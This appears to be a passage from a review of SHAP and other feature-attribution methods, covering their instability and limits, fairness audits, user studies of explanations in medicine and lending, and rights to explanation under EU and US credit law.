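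More computation reduces this kind of noise. When Hwang and colleagues increased the background data for Give Me Some Credit from 100 cases to 1,600, the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49% to 19%. For the diabetes patients, using all the training data as background eliminated almost all disagreement. For the German loans, about 9–13% of pairs still differed when the model was a neural network, because 16 features form 65,536 groups and the program sampled only 1,024 of them, a problem TreeSHAP does not have.

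Some quicker fixes only hide the problem. A bank that always uses the same random seed will get the same explanation every time, but most other seeds might not produce that explanation. Another shortcut is to replace the background data with a few representative cases chosen by clustering. Doing so made repeated runs much more consistent, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, 78–90% of the top-three lists differed from those calculated with all the training data.

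Retraining a model can also change the explanations. Hwang and colleagues also retrained each model with different random seeds while keeping the SHAP settings fixed. This generally changed the explanations more than new background cases did on the two small datasets, but less on the two large ones. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of neural networks that classify heart tracings, attributions from networks trained with different seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52, although all the networks performed well.

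Two equally accurate models may rely on different features, and extra sampling cannot remove the resulting differences in their SHAP values. For a refused applicant, the relevant explanation is the one for the model the bank used. The differences matter more to a researcher who wants to learn what predicts heart disease or default, and to a bank that retrains its model every few months and then gives different reasons to an applicant whose circumstances have not changed.

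### An impossibility theorem

Some limits remain even with exact SHAP values and a single fixed model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, considered an analyst who uses an attribution to work out how a model responds when one feature changes slightly. Their theorem covers any attribution method with two properties:

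- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the background average. This is the same as Shapley's efficiency property.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP has both properties. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the person's value and that some of the background data lie outside that neighbourhood. The type of model must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the person with a simple shape made of straight segments elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size generally are.

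Under these conditions, take any two ways the model might behave near the person, such as a rising score and a falling one. Any test that uses only the attribution to choose between them satisfies

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

where specificity is the worst-case chance of recognizing a rising model and sensitivity is the worst-case chance of recognizing a falling one. A coin toss has 0.5 for each, so its total is also 1. In the worst case, then, the attribution is no better than guessing.

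The proof works by changing the model far from the person. Suppose an applicant wants a 48-month loan, and the background data consist of one 12-month loan and one 84-month loan. Two models depend only on the length of the loan, and both give the applicant a score of 50 and each background case a score of 30. The SHAP value for length is 50 − 30 = +20 in both models. But between 45 and 51 months, one model adds a point for each extra month and the other subtracts one. An applicant who sees "+20" cannot tell whether to ask for a longer loan or a shorter one.

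The theorem concerns the worst case, and training does not produce arbitrary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined specific models. For a simple family of curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn at random from a normal distribution, they proved that at a particular point the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, moved individual features by up to 10% of their range, and found that SHAP values predicted the effect about as well as random guessing. On simple tabular data, methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the person, such as LIME, could do better.

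The theorem does not apply to every model. For a linear model, the direction of a feature's effect follows from its SHAP value and whether the person is above or below average on that feature. If a lender builds its model so that a higher income can never lower the score, the direction for income is known in advance. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. In the loan example, scoring the same applicant at 46 and 50 months would answer the question in two runs, whereas KernelSHAP may need thousands. This comparison shows how the score would change, but not whether the applicant would become more likely to repay.

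Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for decision trees in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could treat other people more than the prediction alone does. If the tree can be of any depth, exact SHAP values for one person are not informative, because trees that share those values can make very different predictions for other people. The values become informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow. Real trees have a maximum depth, so the result is mainly an argument for telling people how complex a model is when explaining its decisions.

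### Why methods disagree

Different attribution methods often attribute the same prediction to different features. Satyapriya Krishna and others, cited by Hwang and colleagues, called this the "disagreement problem". Reyero Lobo and colleagues found conflicting rankings even between methods that remove a feature in the same general way but differ in whether they account for its correlations with other features.

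Raskutti and colleagues think much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. For example, a zero can mean very different things in different methods.

| Method | What a score of zero means |
|---|---|
| Correlation with the outcome | The feature and the outcome have no linear relationship |
| Removing the feature and retraining | The best available model predicts just as well without it |
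| SHAP | The feature's contributions average out to zero for this person |
| nuSHAP | The feature is irrelevant to keeping this person's output the same |

Suppose education affects a person's job, the job affects income, and only income directly affects repayment. Removing education and retraining the model doesn't reduce its accuracy as long as income is included, so that method gives education zero importance. A Shapley value based on predictive accuracy gives education some credit, because it helps to predict repayment when income and job are unknown. Both results are correct, because the methods measure different kinds of relevance. Raskutti and colleagues therefore advise against swapping methods within an analysis, or ranking them against each other, unless they target the same kind.

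This explains why different methods disagree. Repeated runs of SHAP with the same settings can also disagree, but that is due to sampling error. A practical problem remains for regulators, because a lender that may choose any method can pick the one that gives the least embarrassing reasons.

### Reporting SHAP values properly

The simplest precaution is to publish the settings with the values. A useful note might read: "TreeSHAP, unknown features filled in independently, compared with 1,000 approved applicants from 2025, values in log odds."

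Hwang and colleagues also recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the spread. Their report on the German applicant includes these features:

| Feature | Median SHAP value | Range over five runs | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Current account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Size of loan | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
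| Existing credit lines | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

As an illustration, they count a feature as stable if it is in the top three in at least four of the five runs. This applicant had no stable features, while the median applicant in the dataset had three. A bank that saw this table should run more samples before giving the applicant a main reason. Five runs take five times as much computing as one. The ranges also cover only sampling error, so a narrow range does not mean that a SHAP value measures a causal effect.

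### Models simple enough to read

Günther and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which Cynthia Rudin called for an end to post-hoc explanations because they can be "misleading and often wrong". The alternative is a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree or an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. A lender could print the income curve on one page to show an applicant the effect of their present income and of earning a little more.

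An additive model also removes some of SHAP's problems. With independent filling, a feature's SHAP value is the height of its curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height. The feature contributes this same amount in every order, so its contributions cannot cancel as they did in the two-input model. But the causal problem remains. Martin and Haufe point out that even the weights of a linear model can highlight features such as breakfast, which only help to interpret another feature. A readable model can also contain proxies, although they are easier to find.

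How much accuracy an additive model loses depends largely on how much the features interact. The two-input model is an extreme case, because the best additive approximation to it is wrong by 0.5 for all four combinations of inputs. In the earlier example, moving house was a good sign for recent graduates rather than a bad one, and an additive model with no term for that interaction refused the wrong people.

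Evidence from real data also suggests that simplicity can have drawbacks. In Borza and colleagues' experiments with census incomes, the more flexible models were usually more accurate and had a smaller gap between women and men. But the experiments used only one dataset and compared smaller collections of trees with larger ones. They did not compare a complex model with a carefully designed readable one.

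To measure how much less accurate a readable model is than a complex one on its own data, a lender can train both and test them on the same past loans. Suppose they disagree on 500 of 10,000 loans, and the complex model is right on 300 of those and the readable model on the other 200. The complex model is then one percentage point more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.4 points. Some lenders in Black and colleagues' study already gave up 1–2% of performance for a less discriminatory model, and a lender with the same tolerance could accept the readable model here.

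## Do explanations help auditors and decision-makers?

Auditors use explanations to find out why a model treats two groups differently, while loan officers, doctors and fraud analysts use them to decide whether to accept a single prediction. An explanation can be accurate and still fail at either task, so each use needs separate evidence that explanations help.

### Splitting a gap between groups

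One applicant's SHAP values add up to the difference between that applicant's output and the average output in the background data. If an auditor averages the values within each group and subtracts one group's averages from the other's, the background average cancels out:

average output in A − average output in B = Σᵢ (average φᵢ in A − average φᵢ in B)

Each term on the right is one feature's share of the gap. If the auditor counts an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, the gap is the difference in approval rates, which was 12 percentage points in the loan example. Suppose the bank's model uses income and postcode but not race, and the average SHAP values are as follows.

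| | Group A | Group B | Share of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background average | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Income | +3.5 | −3.5 | 7 |
| Postcode | +2.5 | −2.5 | 5 |
| Race | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval rate | 56% | 44% | 12 |

The zero for race does not rule out discrimination, because postcode may be a proxy for race. If the bank picked postcode because it separates the groups, or the model learned to use it in place of a deleted race column, the effect appears in the postcode row.

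The 7 points for income show how much the model's use of income separates the groups, but not whether that use is justified. The application form might leave out a kind of income, such as overtime, that is more common in group B. Income might predict repayment less well in group B. Or another measure, such as the share of income spent on rent, might predict repayment equally well and leave a smaller gap. To check these possibilities, the auditor needs payslips, repayment records for each group and a retrained model.

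### What the split can find

*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, part of SHAP's own documentation, makes the case for the method using a simulated lender with 10,000 borrowers, about half of them women. The men and women are equally likely to default, so any gap in their average predicted risk must come from an error. The simulation introduces errors into the women's records and then uses SHAP to split the resulting gap by feature.

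| Error in women's records | Average predicted risk for women | Feature that SHAP points to |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same as men's | None |
| Income too low, by up to $30,000 | Too high | Reported income |
| Too few late payments | Too low | Late payments |
| Too few defaults (30% instead of 40%) | Same as men's | None |
| Too few defaults, and the model also uses a shopping score that is correlated with sex | Too low | Shopping score |
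| As above, and job histories too short | About the same as men's | Shopping score and job history, in opposite directions |

The split is most useful in the last case. An auditor who looked only at average risk would miss the problem, because the two errors cancel out on average. Women who rarely buy the brand behind the shopping score get worse credit scores than they should, because their short job histories count against them and the shopping score doesn't offset this.

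The missing defaults are harder to trace because SHAP attributes the gap to the shopping score, even though the fault is in the default records. The shopping score is a proxy for sex, and as in Ceccon and colleagues' experiments, wrong labels do most damage when the model has such a proxy. The documentation suggests adding sex to the model to diagnose such faults. In the simulation, this moved the shopping score's whole share of the gap to sex but left job history's share unchanged, which suggested that the labels were wrong in the shopping score case and that the feature itself was wrong in the job history case.

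That test gives a clear result because the simulated men and women are equally likely to default. With real borrowers, the share of the gap attributed to sex would combine labelling errors with any real difference in default rates. The SHAP documentation describes a similar limit for income, since the chart looks the same whether women's incomes are under-reported or really lower. The simulated model is also unusually simple. Each of its trees splits the data only once, so features cannot interact and each has a clear share of the gap.

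Ferrara proposes a more systematic way to find effects that cancel out. The auditor trains a second model to predict each person's group from their SHAP values alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently, even if their approval rates are equal. The test is strict, because a lender that used only income would fail it whenever incomes differed between groups, even if the income data were accurate and relevant.

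Another test in Ferrara's thesis needs no explanations. It takes the model's ranking and the protected attribute, removes the part of each that legitimate features can account for, and checks whether the remainders are related. The auditor has to decide which features are legitimate, and can then detect bias among people with the same qualifications.

A developer can also produce reassuring explanations for a biased model, so auditors need to examine its decisions and people's actual outcomes as well.

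### Do benchmark scores predict usefulness?

Developers often compare explanation methods using benchmarks that involve no people. One benchmark gives the model its features in order of the importance the explanation assigns them and measures how quickly the prediction becomes certain. Another gives higher scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues checked whether such scores predict how useful explanations are to people. They asked 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, to judge whether cases were risky. The 3,735 reviews covered two sets of credit records as well as card payments, incomes and maternal health. Participants always saw the model's score. In most reviews, they also saw the four largest Shapley values, calculated with one of eight value functions.

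The benchmarks did not predict which versions people found clear. One version compares each person only with people whose outputs fall in a chosen range. It had the most concentrated values and the best score for adding features in order (0.95), but its odds of being clear to a participant were about a third lower than average. The version participants found clearest, which fills in each unknown feature independently, had one of the two lowest scores for adding features in order (0.75).

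None of the eight versions made participants measurably more accurate than the model's score alone did. Several made them more confident, and the largest effect multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58. If participants had felt strongly confident in half of their decisions without an explanation, an effect of that size would raise the share to 61%. The researchers warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

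The accuracy result is uncertain. If participants were right 75% of the time without explanations, the margin of error for a typical version would run from about 68% to 82%, so explanations could still have moderately improved or reduced accuracy. The study gives stronger evidence that a good benchmark score does not replace a test with users.

### Trust, confidence and speed

People often say they like explanations. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), most of the heart-care professionals interviewed found SHAP charts quick to read and consistent with their clinical experience, although one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. The layout may explain much of their approval. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with another method among medical students and the general public. Participants trusted the other method more, apparently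 mainly because they preferred text to charts.

*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review in which clear and relevant explanations raised clinicians' trust, but explanations that were confusing or did not suit the task had no effect on it or lowered it.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured trust and confidence separately. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated the age of a foetus from 65 ultrasound images. They did this first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation, which showed similar parts of training images. Adding the explanation raised their average confidence from 3.33 to 3.39 out of 5. Their agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 to 3.00, but this change could be due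 to chance.

The evidence is mixed on whether people can tell when an explanation helps them. In a study of ten clinicians, those who called the explanations helpful tended to improve when they saw them, though the small sample makes this result fragile. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), a study of 86 intensive-care doctors choosing drug doses, found no correlation between how useful doctors said the explanations were and whether the explanations changed their prescriptions. The two studies measured different outcomes, since an explanation can change a dose without improving it.

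There is little evidence that explanations save time. Nicolson and colleagues found that clinicians took an average of 17.2 seconds per image with the model's estimate alone and 19.6 seconds with an explanation, not a significant difference. In Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study, no version reliably sped up reviews, and the one that replaces unknown features with zero made the typical review 16% longer.

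### Accuracy

AI assistance often makes people more accurate, but most of the gain usually comes from the prediction rather than the explanation. In the ultrasound study, seeing the model's estimates cut the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3, but this further improvement was not statistically significant. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates.

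In a larger experiment, reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to judge whether photographed moles were cancerous and 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs. Some participants saw only a model's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images.

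Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 as either a short answer with little or no reasoning, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses or a step-by-step explanation. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a similar test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, with heat maps as explanations.

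The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each group gained compared with working alone. For the radiologists, "prediction only" means the short answer.

| Participants and type of explanation | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeons, heat map | +5.2 | +6.0 | No |
| Radiologists, step-by-step text | +5.0 | +12.2 | Yes |
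| General public, written explanation | +4.8 | +7.7 | No |
| Primary care physicians, written explanation | +25.8 | +17.7 | No |

Part of the radiologists' gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a short answer. The advantage of step-by-step explanations remained after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct, but disappeared when they looked only at cases where all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the kind of advice mattered most. A longer explanation is not necessarily better, since the ranked list raised accuracy by only 2.5 points over working alone.

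Much of the wider evidence is weak. The same review of medical imaging rates only eight of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports gains, but it showed clinicians only correct advice. With that design, any explanation that makes clinicians follow the advice more often will raise their accuracy, even if it would have persuaded them equally well of a wrong answer.

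### Noticing a wrong prediction

A well-known early test found that explanations did not expose a model's mistakes, which is where they would be most valuable. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw explanations with the model's predictions and 231 did not.

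According to a summary of *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their own baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with image-based explanations. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Explanations showing which parts of the image the model had relied on did not prevent this harm.

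Written explanations can make this worse for people who know little about the subject. Xu and colleagues found these percentage-point changes in accuracy among the members of the public judging moles.

| | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations helped more than bare predictions overall because the model was right on ten of every twelve images. If the effects in the table stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, written explanations would beat a bare prediction only when the model was right more than about 58% of the time. In a group for which it was right only half the time, they would lower people's accuracy by 3.9 points, compared with 3.0 for a bare prediction. An explanation that helps on average could therefore widen a gap between groups if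 the model is much less accurate for one of them. In the experiment, however, the researchers had trained the model to perform about equally well on light and dark skin, and AI assistance roughly halved the gap in the public's accuracy between the two.

Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever kind of explanation they saw. This may be partly because the task was hard. Working alone, the physicians named the right disease first only 11.5% of the time, so they had few correct answers that wrong advice could change. Medical students given the same task deferred to the model more often, which suggests that experience also helped. Written explanations had one clear benefit for the physicians, which was that their confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI.

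Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about explanations written by language models. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions but did not make their decisions more accurate. People who saw only the prediction already followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Fewer people outperformed the AI when its explanations were persuasive.

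*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a large benefit from explanations on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants correctly answered 47.5% of the questions the AI got wrong when they saw its explanations, compared with 27.5% when they saw only its answers. They also agreed with more of its correct answers (89.2% against 62.5%). Their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%.

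Differences between tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Someone answering an LSAT question can check each step of an explanation against the text, but someone without medical training may not be able to judge whether a mole's "irregular border" is irregular enough to matter. Loan decisions seem closer to the mole example. A loan officer can check whether an applicant's debt is recorded correctly, but can't use a bar chart to check whether that debt will lead to a default.

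Step-by-step reasoning did not help the radiologists much in spotting errors either. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they followed 30.4% of the step-by-step advice and 30.6% of the short answers. Spitzer and colleagues nevertheless credit step-by-step reasoning with helping doctors spot errors. Their evidence is mainly the comparison with the ranked list, whose wrong first choice the radiologists followed 80% of the time.

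When people see the AI's advice may also matter. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports a suggestion from the skin study that people should commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In the experiment, the order made no difference to final accuracy. But among physicians given written explanations, the share who never answered correctly when the model was wrong was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the model's advice first. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research recommending the opposite, in which suggestions improved diagnosis more when doctors saw them before forming a view. Both findings could be true, because early advice is likely to have more influence whether it is right or wrong.

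A bank can test whether explanations help its loan officers catch a model's mistakes. It could give the officers a set of past applications with known outcomes, including some that the model got wrong, and show explanations to a randomly chosen half. If that half catches no more of the mistakes than the others, the bank cannot count the explanations as a safeguard against errors.

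## What explanation is owed to the person affected?

Loan officers use explanations to judge a score, but refused applicants use them for other purposes. Attributions such as SHAP are more useful for some of those purposes than for others.

| What the applicant wants to do | What they need to know | What SHAP values offer |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the decision | Which facts counted, and how much | A ranking, relative to the background data |
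| Correct an error | The facts the lender has on file | A hint about which record to check first |
| Contest the decision | The rule the lender applied, and whether it may use each fact | Evidence that a particular feature counted |
| Get a different result | What change would be enough | Very little |

In the credit-score example, the applicant scored 40, and debt and postcode each had a SHAP value of −9.17 points. Suppose the lender approves applicants who score at least 50. The SHAP value for debt does not show how much less debt the applicant would have needed for approval. If the lender has recorded someone else's debt by mistake, the applicant can spot the error only by seeing the recorded figure. The applicant cannot realistically move house to get a loan, but may want to argue that the lender should not use postcode at all.

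### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to change, such as "we would have approved you if you had owed $12,000 instead of $30,000". To find one, a program looks for an altered record x′ that is as close as possible to the applicant's real record x but that the model would approve:

minimize d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ t

Here f is the model's score, t is the threshold and d measures the distance between two records. The applicant learns how large a change is needed, and the lender does not have to publish its formula.

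Usually, many different changes would get a rejected applicant approved. Suppose a lender's score rises by one point for every extra $2,000 of income and falls by one point for every $2,000 of debt. An applicant who is ten points short could repay $20,000, earn $20,000 more, or do half of each. All three changes are the same size in dollars. But if incomes have a standard deviation of $25,000 and debts have one of $8,000, the pay rise is 0.8 standard deviations and the repayment is 2.5. A program that looks for the smallest change in standard deviations will recommend the pay rise, even to someone with $20,000 in savings and no prospect of a better job.

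Some counterfactuals describe changes a person cannot make. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, gives the example of an applicant who would have received the loan at the age of 50 or younger. "Actionable recourse" methods suggest only steps a person can take, such as cancelling credit cards. That helps someone who plans to reapply, but it can hide what matters most to someone who wants to contest the refusal, which in this example is evidence of age discrimination. A lender that offers only achievable changes should therefore also disclose which features counted against the applicant.

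### When the advice stops working

Even a change that an applicant can make may not produce the promised result. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her to raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34.

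The counterfactual shows only that the model would approve one record, that of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $14,000. The applicant's plan also assumes that a higher balance would be enough and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and earns more, but the counterfactual guarantees neither. A model made of many decision trees can approve one record and refuse others close to it, and she has no way of knowing whether the bank uses such a model.

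Günther and colleagues propose that lenders attach an "explanation card" to their advice, stating when it holds. To write one, the lender looks for lower and upper limits on each feature such that the model approves every record within them. If the counterfactual lies within these limits, the advice still holds after any change that stays within them. Their sample card, based on a decision tree trained on German loan records, advises an applicant without savings to save 100 Deutschmarks. It states that any higher amount would also work and that housing makes no difference, but that a new job, another dependant or opening a current account might change the result.

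That last condition is strange advice for a bank to give, and the card has the advantage of showing it, which a bare counterfactual would not have done. But the card is long and covers only the present model. If the bank retrains the model or raises its threshold while the applicant is saving, she may meet every condition on the card and still be refused. The bank could prevent this by honouring its advice for a fixed period.

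### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

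Article 15 gives people access to the data an organisation holds about them, which an applicant needs to find an error. For automated decisions covered by Article 22, it adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this meant an explanation of an individual decision or only a general description of the system. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled the dispute in favour of an individual explanation.

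In that case, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer the court calls CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached the result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different people get the same value. So that she could check that this information was true, the expert also wanted the company to list other scores from the six months before and after hers.

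The Court of Justice held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must provide an explanation even if its model is complicated.

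For credit profiles like CK's, the court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. A list of SHAP values alone would be a weaker answer because it lacks this information. For the applicant in the credit-score example, a lender might write: "We used your income, debt and postcode. You scored 40, and we lend from 50. With the same income and postcode, you would have scored 50 if you had owed $12,000 instead of $30,000."

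Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the court ruled that this blanket exclusion breaches the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. That decision can still allow the company to keep its exact formula from an applicant. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have done.

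The main gap in these rights comes from the word "solely" in Article 22. As *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out, the article does not cover a refusal by a bank employee who follows a model's recommendation, as long as the employee doesn't just rubber-stamp it. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. But an applicant can seldom tell how much thought an employee gave to a score.

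### Consumer credit and Article 86 of the AI Act

Two newer EU laws cover decisions in which a person also takes part. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. According to Górski, Article 18(8) entitles the consumer to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks and how the automated processing affected the decision.

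Article 86 of the AI Act is broader. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most kinds of high-risk system, including those used for hiring and for access to public benefits. It gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

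Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead. Likewise, an applicant who has the same right under the GDPR must rely on the GDPR. Article 86 therefore matters most to people such as job candidates whom a recruiter rejects after a language model has ranked the CVs.

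When such a candidate can rely on Article 86 is harder to determine. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 does not postpone Article 86 by name. But for hiring and the other uses that Article 86 covers, the regulation postpones until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify systems as high-risk. It also exempts systems that are on the market or in use before that date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

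A rejected candidate can therefore argue that Article 86 already applies. The employer can argue more convincingly that it owes no explanation under that article before December 2027, or even after that for an older system that nobody has significantly changed. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

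American law has long required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. If the lender used a credit report, it must also name the agency that supplied it, so the applicant can get a free copy and dispute any errors.

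According to the official commentary on Regulation B, giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help them. The reasons must be factors the lender scored, and the lender may not leave out a main reason even if the applicant would find it odd. But the lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding "too short". A lawful notice can therefore give people less information than a SHAP chart would, and far less than a counterfactual would.

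The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on how these rules apply to complex models. It took the position that lenders may not use a model if they cannot identify the specific reasons for its refusals, and that they may not pick the nearest item from the regulator's sample list if the real reason is something else. Circulars only interpret the law, and the bureau can withdraw them, but the duty to give specific reasons would remain because it comes from the statute and the regulation.

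### How lenders choose the reasons

Regulation B does not prescribe one method, but its commentary describes two acceptable ones. Both identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and approves anyone with at least 52.

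| Factor | This applicant | All applicants | Applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 10 | 18 | 14 |
| Length of credit history | 12 | 17 | 19 |
| Income | 20 | 21 | 20 |
| Total | 42 | 56 | 53 |

This person lost the most points on debt when compared with the average for all applicants (8, against 5 for credit history), but on credit history when compared with the average for those who just passed (7, against 4 for debt). Both explanations are lawful. For a model that adds up points like this one, these gaps equal the SHAP values, apart from their sign, when unknown features are filled in independently. Choosing which group's average to compare against is the same as choosing the background data for SHAP.

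With a more complex model, the lender calculates SHAP values, ranks the features that lowered the score and translates the top few into standard phrases. When the SHAP calculation fills in missing features, doing so independently suits American law better than preserving the correlations between them, because preserving correlations can assign a value to a feature the model never scored. Translating features into standard phrases can also lose information. If the model has five features about credit cards, the lender has to decide whether to combine them into one reason, which can change which reasons reach the top four.

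FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford University ran the best-known tests of such methods. In 2022 they reported on tools from seven companies and open-source tools, applied to credit models of varying complexity. In one test, they altered the features a tool had picked out and measured how much the model's prediction changed. Some tools reliably identified features that mattered to a refusal, even in complex models, but no tool did best on every test.

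These results counter the objection that nobody can give accurate reasons for a complex model's decisions. The choice of tool still matters, because the poorer ones would have given applicants worse reasons. Even an accurate reason may not help an applicant, because a feature can strongly affect the score and be one the applicant cannot change.

### Does a right to explanation help?

Górski doubts that technical explanations give consumers much they can use. Some consumers are told only that an AI system was involved, while others get formulas and weights with no link to their own situation. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply but the applicant is no better off. Górski proposes reading the right to an explanation more broadly, so that the lender must justify its decision under the law as well as describe how the model produced it.

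A lender can explain a refusal by telling the applicant that their postcode lowered the score, but to justify it, the lender would have to show that it was entitled to count postcode. The Consumer Credit Directive limits lenders to relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances that is necessary and proportionate, and it is not obvious that a postcode qualifies. An applicant needs to argue this point to contest the refusal, but the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment requires the company to explain the procedure and principles it applied, not to justify them.

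In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) is more optimistic because it sees an explanation as the first step towards a complaint. It wants the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard to apply to Article 86 as well, so that an explanation reveals enough for a consumer to recognise a breach, such as biased data or missing human oversight, and take it to a regulator. This is plausible for oversight, since a person can learn whether anyone reviewed their case, but less plausible for bias, which an auditor can detect only by comparing outcomes across many people.

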